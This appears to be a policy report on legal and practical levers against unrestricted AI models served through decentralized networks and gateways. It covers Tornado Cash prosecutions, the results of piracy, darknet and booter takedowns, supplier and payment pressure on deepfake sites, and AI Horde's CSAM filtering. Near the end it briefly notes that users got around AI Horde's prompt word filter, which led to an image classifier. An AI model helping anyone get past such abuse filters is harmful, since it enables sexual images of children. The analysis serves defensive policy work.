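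American prosecutors charged Storm, who lives in the United States, with conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate sanctions. They said that he and his partners kept running and promoting the service after learning that criminals used it, and that they hoped to profit from its token. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money transmitting count and could not agree on the other two.

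Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla in September 2025 to overturn the conviction and acquit him on the remaining counts. She heard argument in April 2026 but had not ruled by late August, when she postponed the retrial on the two undecided counts to April 26, 2027. Those counts carry up to 40 years in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

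Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is not liable merely for serving customers it knows are infringing copyright. Inner City Press (2026) reported that prosecutors told Judge Failla the case was "inapposite" because Storm's conduct was nothing like Cox's. They are right that *Cox* interprets civil copyright law, and Cox had at least warned its customers. But both cases depend partly on whether someone who knows about misuse and continues anyway therefore intends it, so Failla's answer could matter to the operator of an AI gateway.

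Storm also complains of a double standard. Court documents showed that Chainalysis, the company that helped the government trace transactions, had run a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees. Relayers are the closest equivalent in this case to paid node operators, because they are paid to process strangers' requests under rules that someone else wrote. The prosecutors concentrated on the people who built and promoted the service.

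### The prosecution of Alexey Pertsev

Police in Amsterdam arrested Pertsev, a Russian citizen who lived near the city, two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's summary, states that he developed and maintained the tool from July 2019 until his arrest.

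A Tornado Cash developer argued that he had only made a tool and could not answer for what others did with it. The judges replied that the contracts ran automatically and were hard to change because their designers had wanted them that way. heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes their conclusion that Tornado Cash "works as intended". They therefore considered him a perpetrator of the laundering, even though control had been handed to a DAO.

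The Dutch judges and the Fifth Circuit drew opposite lessons from the same unchangeable code, but their rulings are compatible. The American judges were interpreting the word "property" and did not address whether the designers were guilty of a crime. The Dutch reasoning is more worrying for an AI developer, because someone who deliberately builds a network with no way to remove a model could not then argue in defense that removal is impossible.

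Pertsev has appealed, and he left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports that the appeal court had set no date by mid-2026, and that a moderator at an industry event hoped for a hearing in 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, says the first court in effect treated code as the criminal, and compares this to storming a car maker's office because someone used its car to flee a robbery. The comparison is only partly fair, because car makers do not usually take part in the escape, and the dispute in the appeal is largely about how much of the system Pertsev still ran.

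That dispute centers on the website, which the developers could still change after the contracts were fixed. The prosecution said most transactions went through it. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025), one spectator's account from memory of a preliminary hearing, reports that the evidence consisted of 123 records from a single relayer over one week. The defense called that sample too small to show that criminals had used the website. The spectator added that the developers could not have stopped the money by controlling the website, because users could bypass it.

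### Publishing code and running a service

Storm's lawyers argue that the government is punishing him for writing open-source software, which the First Amendment protects as speech, according to Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial*. The argument has some support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

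A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the appeals court whose rulings bind Failla agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that code also does something when a computer runs it, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Prosecutors can also argue that Storm's offense was running a business, which would be conduct even if all the code were protected.

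No appeals court has decided whether a model's weights are speech. Source code is easier to defend as speech because a programmer can read it and learn from it, while billions of numbers mean little to a reader. But researchers study weights, and a ban on publishing them would restrict that work. If courts followed *Corley*, a person who posts an altered model would probably have some protection, but a government could still restrict the file because of what it does. The gateway and the node operators would have a much weaker claim to protection, since they run the model for other people.

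### Bills to protect developers who hold no money

Congress has considered laws to protect developers. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a bipartisan bill to shield developers from criminal prosecution followed in February 2026. Supporters generally argue that developers should need a money transmitter's license only if they can take or move customers' money.

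This rule makes sense for payments, because licensing exists largely to stop businesses from losing, stealing or laundering the money they handle. It fits AI less well, because a network that produces a fake nude picture has not mishandled anything belonging to its customer, and the victim is usually not a customer. The nearest equivalent to custody would be control over individual requests. A rule protecting people who lack that control would cover someone who only publishes software, and perhaps the designers of Petals, but not a gateway that chooses the models and can close accounts.

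It would also reward developers for giving up control. That can make customers safer when a network holds money, since no operator can take their deposits, but when a network serves an image model, it removes the person who could have blocked the abuse.

### What made someone responsible

In these cases, judges and prosecutors looked mainly for four things: power to change the software, control of the website, income, and knowledge. Power to change the software counted most in Ooki's case, where control of the keys made the token holders an organization that could be sued. Chutes controls what its miners' machines run, so it has at least as much power as Ooki's members had. The designers of Petals can publish a new version, but volunteers can keep running the old one.

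Control of the website mattered even though no one could control the underlying contracts. Judge Orrick ordered Ooki's site shut because the public used it to reach the software. The public reaches an AI network through a gateway in the same way, and customers who want to pay by card would find it harder to replace than someone who can send instructions straight to a blockchain.

Income helped show that Ooki and Lido were businesses, since both kept a share of what passed through them. Ooki's liability did not depend on knowledge, because a company can break a registration rule without meaning to, but knowledge was central to the criminal cases. *Tornado Cash* (2024), by the Dutch law firm Hertoghs advocaten, discusses how specific Pertsev's knowledge had to be and when he needed to have it. A developer who reads in the news that thieves use a service has less specific knowledge than one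 who receives a list of stolen coins.

### Finding the defendants and collecting the money

Even a victim with a strong claim needs a court that has jurisdiction over the defendant. Judge Orrick had jurisdiction over Ooki DAO because the statute let him count contacts with the whole United States, and the founders had promoted the platform while in the country. Someone suing under state law usually has to show that the defendant had contacts with the state where they sue. Lido's founders were harder to reach. One lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown.

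A judgment is also harder to enforce when the defendant lives abroad. An American judgment has no automatic force in other countries, so the winner must ask a court where the defendant lives to recognize it. That court may refuse if the defendant never received proper notice under its rules. A court in Singapore, for example, might not accept service through a chat box, even if a judge in San Francisco did. Many countries also will not collect another government's fines.

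Cryptocurrency adds another obstacle because a court officer cannot seize tokens without the owner's keys. A court can still reach them if they are held at an exchange that obeys court orders, or if the owner hands them over to avoid jail for contempt. The CFTC had a fallback in the Ooki case. In its earlier $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, it had found the two founders liable as members for debts arising from the DAO's violations. A private victim cannot make such a finding and would have to prove in court who the members were.

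Criminal prosecutors can also use arrest and extradition, but they too depend on where people live. Storm was arrested in the United States and Pertsev in the Netherlands. Semenov also faces American charges, and Willkie described his case as still open in August 2025, after a jury had reached a verdict on Storm.

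## Did lawsuits, shutdowns and sanctions reduce use of distributed services?

A court or police force can win its case against a service without reducing the activity it wanted to stop, because users may go elsewhere. Economists and computer scientists have measured what happened after several well-known cases. None involved AI, but some of the services had a lot in common with inference networks.

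It is hard to estimate how use would have changed without a lawsuit, shutdown or sanction. Music piracy, for example, was already falling in some years, and attacks on websites often dip at Christmas. The better studies compare people or countries that an action affected strongly with others that it barely affected. Total activity across all similar services is a more useful measure than visits to a closed website, which always collapse.

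### Lawsuits against individual file sharers

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body, began suing individual Americans for sharing music. The share of internet users who downloaded music then fell by half, according to Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers*, a telephone survey of 1,358 people. A fifth of those who still downloaded music said they did so less because of the lawsuits.

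That is a very large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey had no comparison group, and it relied on people admitting to a stranger that they did something the industry was suing others for. Some may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by tracking the behavior of more than 2,000 file sharers. Sharing fell after the legal threats, and heavy and light sharers reacted differently. But plenty of music stayed available, since a small number of sharers can supply everyone else. Because the lawsuits were national news, the researchers could not easily find unaffected American file sharers for comparison.

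### Closing one popular service

LimeWire stopped distributing its file-sharing program in October 2010, after a federal judge in New York ordered it to. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* reports that, in surveys by the market research company NPD Group, the share of US internet users who used file-sharing services fell from 12 percent in the third quarter of 2010 to 9 percent in the fourth. According to TechSpot, 5,549 people completed the later survey.

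NPD preferred to compare the 9 percent with the 16 percent it had found in late 2007. SiliconANGLE's *NPD Group Believes Shuttering LimeWire has Caused Dip in American P2P Piracy* (2011) objected that this did not show how much of the fall came before the closure. The third-quarter figure shows that four of the seven percentage points did.

Some users switched to other programs. MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered peer to peer music sharing declines* (2011) reports that LimeWire's share of music file sharers fell from 56 to 32 percent between the two quarters. FrostWire, a rival built from LimeWire's open-source code, rose from 10 to 21 percent, and the BitTorrent program µTorrent rose from 8 to 12 percent.

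These percentages make the switching look bigger than it was, because the total number of users was shrinking. NPD estimated that 16 million people shared music in the fourth quarter, which implies about 21 million in the third. On those figures, LimeWire lost roughly seven million users, while FrostWire and µTorrent together gained about one and a half million. Most of the people who left LimeWire seem to have stopped sharing files, at least for the first few weeks. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have stopped anyway.

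In January 2012, the US Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a storage site where users posted films for others to download or stream. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) uses weekly figures from three major Hollywood studios for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. In the month before the closure, nearly 17 percent of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with fewer than 2 percent in the United States. If the closure sent people to legal shops, sales should have risen more in countries where more people had used Megaupload, such as Spain.

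Danaher and Smith estimate that digital film revenues were 6.5 to 8.5 percent higher in the 18 weeks after the Megaupload shutdown than they would otherwise have been. Their study is stronger evidence than the LimeWire surveys because it compares countries, but it covers only 12, relies on data from the studios, and measures sales rather than piracy. All digital viewing, including subscriptions, made up about 7 percent of what consumers worldwide spent on films in 2012, so even an 8.5 percent rise would have added only about 0.6 percent to the total.

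*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, however, finds that the same closure's effect on cinema ticket sales varied from film to film. Blockbusters may have gained sales, while smaller films seem to have lost them, probably because fewer people saw pirated copies and recommended the films to friends.

The least encouraging result comes from Germany, where police closed kino.to in June 2011. The site linked to unlicensed films and television series and had 79 percent of the German market. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compares records of every web page that 5,000 people in Germany visited that year with the same records for 5,000 people in each of France, Italy and the UK.

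German visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent relative to the other countries. Visits by people who had used kino.to fell by about 27 percent, far less than the site's market share would suggest, because these users quickly found other sites. There was little sign that they turned to licensed services. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the study, described the decline as short-lived.

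The closure also made further enforcement harder. Over the following six months, the market split about equally between the site that had been second-largest, a new site called kinoX.to, and 17 smaller sites combined. The police would then have had to act against 19 sites to achieve what had previously taken one raid.

News coverage seems to have attracted new users. People who had never visited kino.to but clicked on an article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. Most of the increase came from readers of articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. People who click on such articles may already have been curious about piracy, so the articles may have caused only part of the increase.

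### Blocking one website or many

Courts in several European countries have ordered internet providers to block the Pirate Bay, the Swedish index of torrent files. *Baywatch*, by Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, studied the Dutch block with a consumer survey and a tool for monitoring BitTorrent. A small group of people said they had stopped or reduced their downloading from illegal sources, but the share of the Dutch population who downloaded from them stayed the same. The survey depends on honest answers about illegal behavior, but the monitoring does not, and it detected only slight changes among Dutch BitTorrent users.

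Britain offers a better test because its courts ordered blocks of different sizes. Internet providers blocked the Pirate Bay alone in 2012, 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) found that the first block had only a small effect on total piracy and none on paid streaming. The second reduced piracy significantly and increased the use of paid services. After the third, visits to the blocked sites fell by 90 percent. Danaher and Hersh (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, estimated that affected users' visits to legal subscription sites rose by 7 to 12 percent.

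Danaher and co-authors attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. When one site disappears, users go to the next one they know, but when dozens disappear together, they have to search for an unfamiliar site and learn how it works, so a subscription starts to seem easier.

This explanation is convincing, but the legal services also changed, which could account for part of the shift to paid viewing. Netflix opened in Britain only a few months before the 2012 block, and by late 2014 the legal services were better known and had more to watch.

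### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymity software such as Tor, where people trade drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Some markets closed after police raids, some closed voluntarily, and others closed when their administrators stole their customers' money. The study used about 133 million Bitcoin transactions to follow users from one market to another.

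After a market closed, total trading volume across all markets recovered in an average of nine days and a median of three. About 66 percent of the users who moved went to the same market, usually the biggest one still open. Users who moved had typically traded ten times as much as those who did not, so the closures mainly removed people who traded little.

The study has no comparison group, but a recovery within days makes a lasting effect unlikely. A more serious weakness is that it relies on a tracing company, Chainalysis, to match Bitcoin addresses to markets. It would also miss anyone who switched to a different cryptocurrency.

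Sellers could move so easily partly because they kept their reputations. *Online Black-Markets* describes how, after the FBI seized Silk Road, the first big market, in October 2013, sellers used the same encryption keys elsewhere to prove who they were.

Sellers have also responded to recent shutdowns by moving elsewhere. In June 2025, police in several European countries closed Archetyp, a drug market with about 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users. They arrested its administrator in Spain and seized assets worth €7.8 million, according to Riehle (2025), in *Darknet Trading Platform ‘Archetyp Market’ Shut Down*. Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market* reports that within hours sellers were proving their identities to old customers on forums, and that many moved to two rival markets. TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest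 Running Darknet Market Archetyp* adds that many sellers now avoid markets altogether and deal with customers through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. TRM Labs sells tracing services to the police, so it has an interest in reporting that sellers keep adapting.

### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people who could not carry them out themselves, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to interrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game. Of all the services in these studies, booters are probably the most like a gateway to an unrestricted model, because they rent out computing capacity through a simple website and some resell it to smaller sites through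 a programming interface.

On December 14, 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using four data sets: two from networks of decoy servers that attackers try to misuse, one of alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and one of the totals that booters publish about themselves.

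Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. The new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had almost the same name. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks, apparently because small new booters opened. The two biggest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived the operation.

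In May 2023 the authorities seized the web addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The operators of the nine had learned from the first seizure, and typically had a new site running an hour after registering its address.

The study's main weakness is that the first operation took place around Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no such operation. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. An earlier operation against 15 addresses, in December 2018, also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that three days later, one of those booters had a new address among the world's million most popular websites. The police had seized its customer-facing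 website, but the machines that carried out the attacks probably stayed online.

Warnings to customers may have been more cost-effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using one is a crime. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. Police forces elsewhere in Europe have since copied the idea with mixed results.

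### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

The US Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, tested enforcement against software that nobody could switch off. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines the sanctions using public Ethereum blockchain records from January 2020 to December 2023.

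Weekly transactions fell by 72 percent on average after the announcement in August 2022. The number of new depositing addresses fell even further, from about 297 a week to 70. Both figures were still low when the data ended 16 months later. The contracts kept working, but the main websites for reaching them went offline and some cryptocurrency exchanges began to refuse transactions connected with the contracts.

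Tornado Cash hides a user's money among other people's, so it works less well with fewer users. The service looks less damaged when measured by the amount of money in its pools. Three of the four pools that Brownworth and colleagues studied held more on average after the sanctions than before, but the earlier average is easier to exceed because it includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up. The largest pool, which held most of the money, shrank.

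The sanctions also showed how few companies the service depended on. Firms called block builders choose which transactions go into each new Ethereum block. Many continued to include Tornado Cash transactions until August 2023, when a trial court upheld the sanctions. Builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks then stopped including them. By the end of the year, one firm, Titan Builder, was adding nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the big builders still handled. It probably did not do this for the money, since blocks containing these transactions earned lower fees.

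The report does not compare the service with a similar one, and cryptocurrency prices had slumped in 2022, so some of the fall in use might have happened without the sanctions. It also does not show whether users moved to other mixers. Blockchain addresses do not reveal nationality, so nobody can tell how many remaining users were Americans breaking the law and how many were foreigners to whom the sanctions mostly did not apply.

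### How the results compare

The table separates the effect on the services that the authorities targeted from the effect on the activity as a whole.

| Action | Targeted services | Activity as a whole | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits against music sharers, US, 2003 | Not applicable | Share of internet users downloading music fell by half, by their own account | Survey taken within months |
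| LimeWire closed, 2010 | Share of file sharers fell from 56% to 32% | Fell from 12% to 9% of US internet users | One quarter measured |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Closed | Piracy not measured; digital film revenue rose 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks measured |
| kino.to closed, 2011 | Closed | Visits to pirate sites fell 4.5% | Six months measured |
| Pirate Bay blocked, Netherlands | Blocked | Share of people downloading illegally did not change | No lasting effect |
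| 53 sites blocked, UK, 2014 | Visits fell 90% | Piracy fell; use of legal subscriptions rose 7–12% | Block stayed in place |
| 24 darknet markets closed, 2011–2019 | Closed | Fell briefly | Nine days on average |
| 48 booters seized, 2022 | Revived sites had 80–90% fewer visits | Attacks fell 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2022 | Transactions fell 72% | Use of other mixers not measured | At least 16 months |

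Enforcement nearly always hurt the service it targeted, but it reduced overall activity much less, and the effect often faded within weeks. Users returned fastest where they traded with one another regularly and already knew of other services, as on darknet markets.

Acting against many services at once worked better than acting against one, most clearly in the British blocks, but the benefit was limited. The booter operation targeted three times as many addresses as the 2018 operation, yet its effect lasted about as long. It left half the market open, including the two biggest sellers, so customers did not have to search very hard.

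Measures that stayed in force also reduced use more than raids did. Britain's blocks and the Tornado Cash sanctions kept access difficult, while a raid disrupted operators for about a week. Similarly, the British advertisements had an effect only while the campaign ran. This evidence is limited to three examples, and no study directly compared a lasting measure with a raid on the same service.

Lawful alternatives probably explain much of the difference between piracy and crime. People cut off from pirated films could rent or subscribe, and some did after the Megaupload closure and the larger British blocks. In a later NPD survey, 40 percent of Americans who had downloaded music illegally in 2011 said they had stopped or cut back in 2012, mainly because of free, legal streaming. Quintais and Poort (2019) argue in *The Decline of Online Piracy* that markets, not enforcement, drive infringement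 down, but the British results suggest the two can work together. Customers of booters and drug markets have no lawful substitute, so nearly all the demand remains.

### Which findings apply to unrestricted models?

Users of AI gateways can switch at least as easily as viewers of kino.to could, because many gateways copy the same programming interface. Closing one gateway would therefore probably have little effect on total use, and newspaper articles about the closure might advertise other gateways.

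Judging by the booter seizures, a gateway's owner could be back within a day if the node operators' machines were still running, but many customers would not follow. Most visitors to the seized booters were not very sophisticated. About 2 percent of visits came through a public proxy or similar disguise, and none came through Tor. Someone who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate on impulse may be similar, and might give up if the usual website disappeared. A man who has collected abuse images for years is more like the heavy traders on the darknet, who moved to another market within days. The number of users could therefore fall by more than the harm does.

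Shutting down a service cannot remove model weights that people have already downloaded, and many unrestricted models run on a good home computer. In this respect they are harder to suppress than anything in the table. Someone who has downloaded a small model can run it without anyone else's help, whereas booter customers need other people's machines and LimeWire users needed other people's files.

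A larger model, such as one with 400 billion parameters, takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That would fill ten 80-gigabyte data-center graphics cards, before counting the memory needed to handle users' requests. Compression can shrink the model several times over, but not enough to fit on an ordinary home graphics card. Somebody has to buy or rent the hardware and pay for its electricity every day.

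A fall in use threatens a paid inference network more than it threatened Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash's contracts cost their creators nothing while unused, so they could survive a 72 percent fall in transactions. A node operator who lost 72 percent of the income from their GPUs would probably rent them to somebody else. Bittensor reduces this risk by paying miners in newly issued tokens, so their pay does not depend directly on the number of customers. But the value of those tokens depends on confidence in the network. Tornado Cash's governance token lost about 60 percent of its market value within days of the sanctions, and a similar fall in Bittensor's token would immediately cut the value of its miners' pay.

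A volunteer network such as AI Horde does not have this problem, because its operators already work for nothing. Lawsuits might frighten them more easily, though, as they apparently frightened many music sharers in 2003. But plaintiffs would first have to identify the operators from the dispatcher's records.

Losing users would also do less damage to an AI network than to a file-sharing network or a mixer. File sharing gets worse when fewer people offer files, and a mixer with fewer customers hides them less well. An AI model's answers do not get worse as customers leave, as long as somebody still pays for the machine it runs on.

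Lawful alternatives could reduce demand. A security tester or a writer of violent fiction might prefer a mainstream service that accepted their requests, just as some pirates preferred Netflix. The networks would then have fewer respectable customers and less money. Demand for abuse images and fake nudes of real women would remain, because no lawful service can offer them.

For that group, the realistic aim may be the one that *Taking Down Booters* sets for the police, which is to turn an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. The post summarizes the booter study on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers in Cambridge. In the booter market, ten suppliers received 97 percent of the requests that other programs sent to the seized sites, so many small resellers seem to have depended on a few large ones. If AI gateways also share a few suppliers of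 computing power, action against those suppliers could interrupt many gateways at once, whereas seizing web addresses would leave the machines running.

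## Which companies and insiders can still cut off an unrestricted model?

Customers who lose one gateway can usually find another, but many gateways buy services from the same few companies. Those companies can cut off a gateway without a court order. Some people inside the networks can also block requests or stop paying the operators whose machines answer them.

### What a network buys from others

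| The network needs | Who controls it | What moves them | What remains if they withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The company or volunteers who run it | Lawsuits, regulators, their own suppliers | Other gateways and the node operators' machines |
| Domain name | The registrar that sells it and the registry that runs endings such as .com | Court orders, police seizures, complaints | The service, usually under another name |
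| Model library | Companies such as Hugging Face and Civitai | Copyright notices, criminal law, press reports, payment companies | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Card payments | Card networks and processors such as Stripe | Officials' letters, bad publicity, their own rules | Free services and payment in cryptocurrency |
| Token exchange | Companies that trade cryptocurrency for money | Sanctions, licensing and money-laundering law | The tokens, which are harder to turn into money |
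| App store | Apple and Google | Regulators, press reports | Websites and programming interfaces |
| Rented hardware | Cloud companies and data centers | Court orders, their own terms of use | Machines that node operators own |

Many websites that make fake nudes rely on the same few companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in through Google. These were ordinary websites rather than decentralized networks, but a network's gateway needs the same services.

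The law seldom forces such suppliers to act. Ding and her co-authors read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly targeted technology companies. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that lacked "reasonable safeguards". None of the five targeted card companies or cloud providers. Under *Taamneh*, a supplier that treats all its customers alike is also unlikely to be held liable for aiding and abetting, at least until it learns what a particular customer is doing.

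Most of the pressure is therefore informal. In 2025, attorneys general from 47 states wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, urging them to find and remove sellers of deepfake tools. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps from their stores after press coverage in 2026, and Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok as well.

### Civitai and the card companies

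Civitai is a website where people share image models and pay to generate pictures with them. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site banned several kinds of extreme content and made pictures of real people harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that they would soon be unable to pay by card, and the processor stopped serving the site a day earlier than announced.

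On May 22 Civitai said it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Legislation was probably another reason. Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that same week.

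Users copied many of the models before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organized effort that saved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban still made such models harder to find for people who knew only Civitai.

The card companies changed what Civitai would host but did not put it out of business. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) announced a separate site that takes cards and bans sexual content, while the original site continued to allow it. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* lists new features as late as July 2026.

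Payment pressure also affects lawful material. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic models in general and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a complaint that similar action against the games site Itch.io was "hamstringing the future of arts and communication". A processor earns little from any one small site, so it has little reason to sort lawful material from unlawful material.

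Chutes would be vulnerable to the same pressure, though less so. If its card processor, Stripe, dropped it, experienced users could still pay in cryptocurrency, but someone who has never owned any might not bother. AI Horde charges nothing for requests, so a card company could not cut off its customers. But it could make the servers harder to pay for, because in 2023 the founder was covering their cost with donations through Patreon, a subscription site.

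### MrDeepFakes and the supplier nobody has named

MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. It had more than 650,000 users, according to Ding et al. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the notice on its homepage, which blamed an unnamed "critical service provider" for permanently ending service and said lost data made it impossible to continue. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

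*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether the vote and the closure reduced activity on three other sites, using weekly post counts from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without these events, the study combined other pornographic categories on each site into a mix whose weekly posts had closely tracked those in the deepfake category before the vote.

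Activity rose on all three sites. One forum's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 111 more people a week began posting after at least two months of silence. On another site, posts labeled as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while the "fakes" and "celebrities" categories did not change significantly. A board for adult requests on 4chan, an anonymous discussion site, received about 3,294 more posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from that board and found that 86 percent asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private people such as classmates and coworkers.

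The study shows that the closure did not stop the growth of sexual deepfakes. It is weaker evidence that users moved from MrDeepFakes to these sites, because it counted posts and did not track individual users. On the first forum the increase began in March, before either event, and 4chan had just returned from an 11-day outage. Image generators were also improving, which would have increased the number of deepfakes without much affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison.

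MrDeepFakes may also have been less central than its reputation suggested. An earlier study counted 1,880 people who had posted material there, while two of the three surviving sites each had more than 10,000 in comparable sections.

### Two months of action against Kiwi Farms

The best record of what happens when many suppliers leave the same customer comes from outside AI. The customer was Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organize harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) followed the forum's posts and estimated traffic through the second half of 2022.

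In August of that year, a member's false report of murders sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare, which protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, drop it. Cloudflare said on August 31 that it would rather act on a court order than on public opinion. Three days later it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor took over but withdrew after two days. Other suppliers also cut the forum off, including a domain name provider and some of the largest companies that carry internet traffic between networks.

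The publicity helped the forum at first. Searches for its name rose sevenfold and visits rose by about half. The forum then went completely offline for a week in September and for another in late October. Some members talked on the messaging app Telegram during these outages, but they returned as soon as the forum did, and its main rival gained no significant activity.

By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen to about half their earlier levels. About 87 percent of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members. The effect was large and lasted longer than the effects of most police raids on other services. But the data stop two months after the forum's final return, and the traffic figures are a commercial firm's estimates.

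Vu and his co-authors concluded that a series of court orders against individual suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless someone also stops the people who maintain the service. Kiwi Farms' owner had kept a full copy of the forum and worked hard to restore it. The owner of an AI gateway would have less to restore, and customers would have less reason to wait for it to return, because the models are available elsewhere and customers don't come for an archive of old conversations.

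Civitai gave way to payment pressure because it was selling something, but such pressure has limits. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all banned Kiwi Farms in 2016 without reducing the forum's activity, since members did not pay to post.

### Companies that supply the computing power

A hardware supplier can refuse to run a particular model. In 2023 Google's Colab service, which lets people use its computers through a web browser, began banning Pygmalion, a model for role-play conversations. The monthly text output of AI Horde, a decentralized network, roughly tripled. dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*, a collection of posts by AI Horde's founder, attributes part of the growth to the ban. Versions of Pygmalion produced more than half of the texts that month, which fits the explanation, though interest in chatbots was rising everywhere that spring. Colab's ban seems to have sent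 users to AI Horde.

At about the same time, Stability AI, which makes image models, withdrew graphics cards it had been lending to AI Horde. The network kept running because volunteers owned most of its other machines.

Chutes depends on suppliers more formally. Outside companies may run its Standard models, and Chutes reserves the right to suspend a customer immediately if the supplier requires it. The supplier can also limit a model to certain countries or have it withdrawn with little notice. A victim who persuaded the supplier that a customer was making unlawful pictures could therefore get a faster result than from a court. None of this applies to the protected models on miners' machines, where Chutes itself decides what to offer.

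### How AI Horde came to filter images

AI Horde's founder banned CSAM from the beginning, despite being unsure whether generating it for private use was illegal everywhere. dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* describes the first filter, which ran in the central dispatcher and compared each prompt with patterns of forbidden words. Some users kept finding ways around it, and after weeks of work the founder decided this was "a losing game".

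A second filter now checks the pictures themselves on the volunteers' machines. After a machine generates an image, a separate AI model scores how well certain words describe it. The software blocks the image only if the scores suggest both a child and sexual content. At first the filter also blocked nude pictures of pregnant women, because the scoring model associated them with infants, so the founder adjusted the thresholds. In the founder's own tests, the filter made few mistakes, mostly with anime drawings. AI Horde's FAQ still has entries about both filters.

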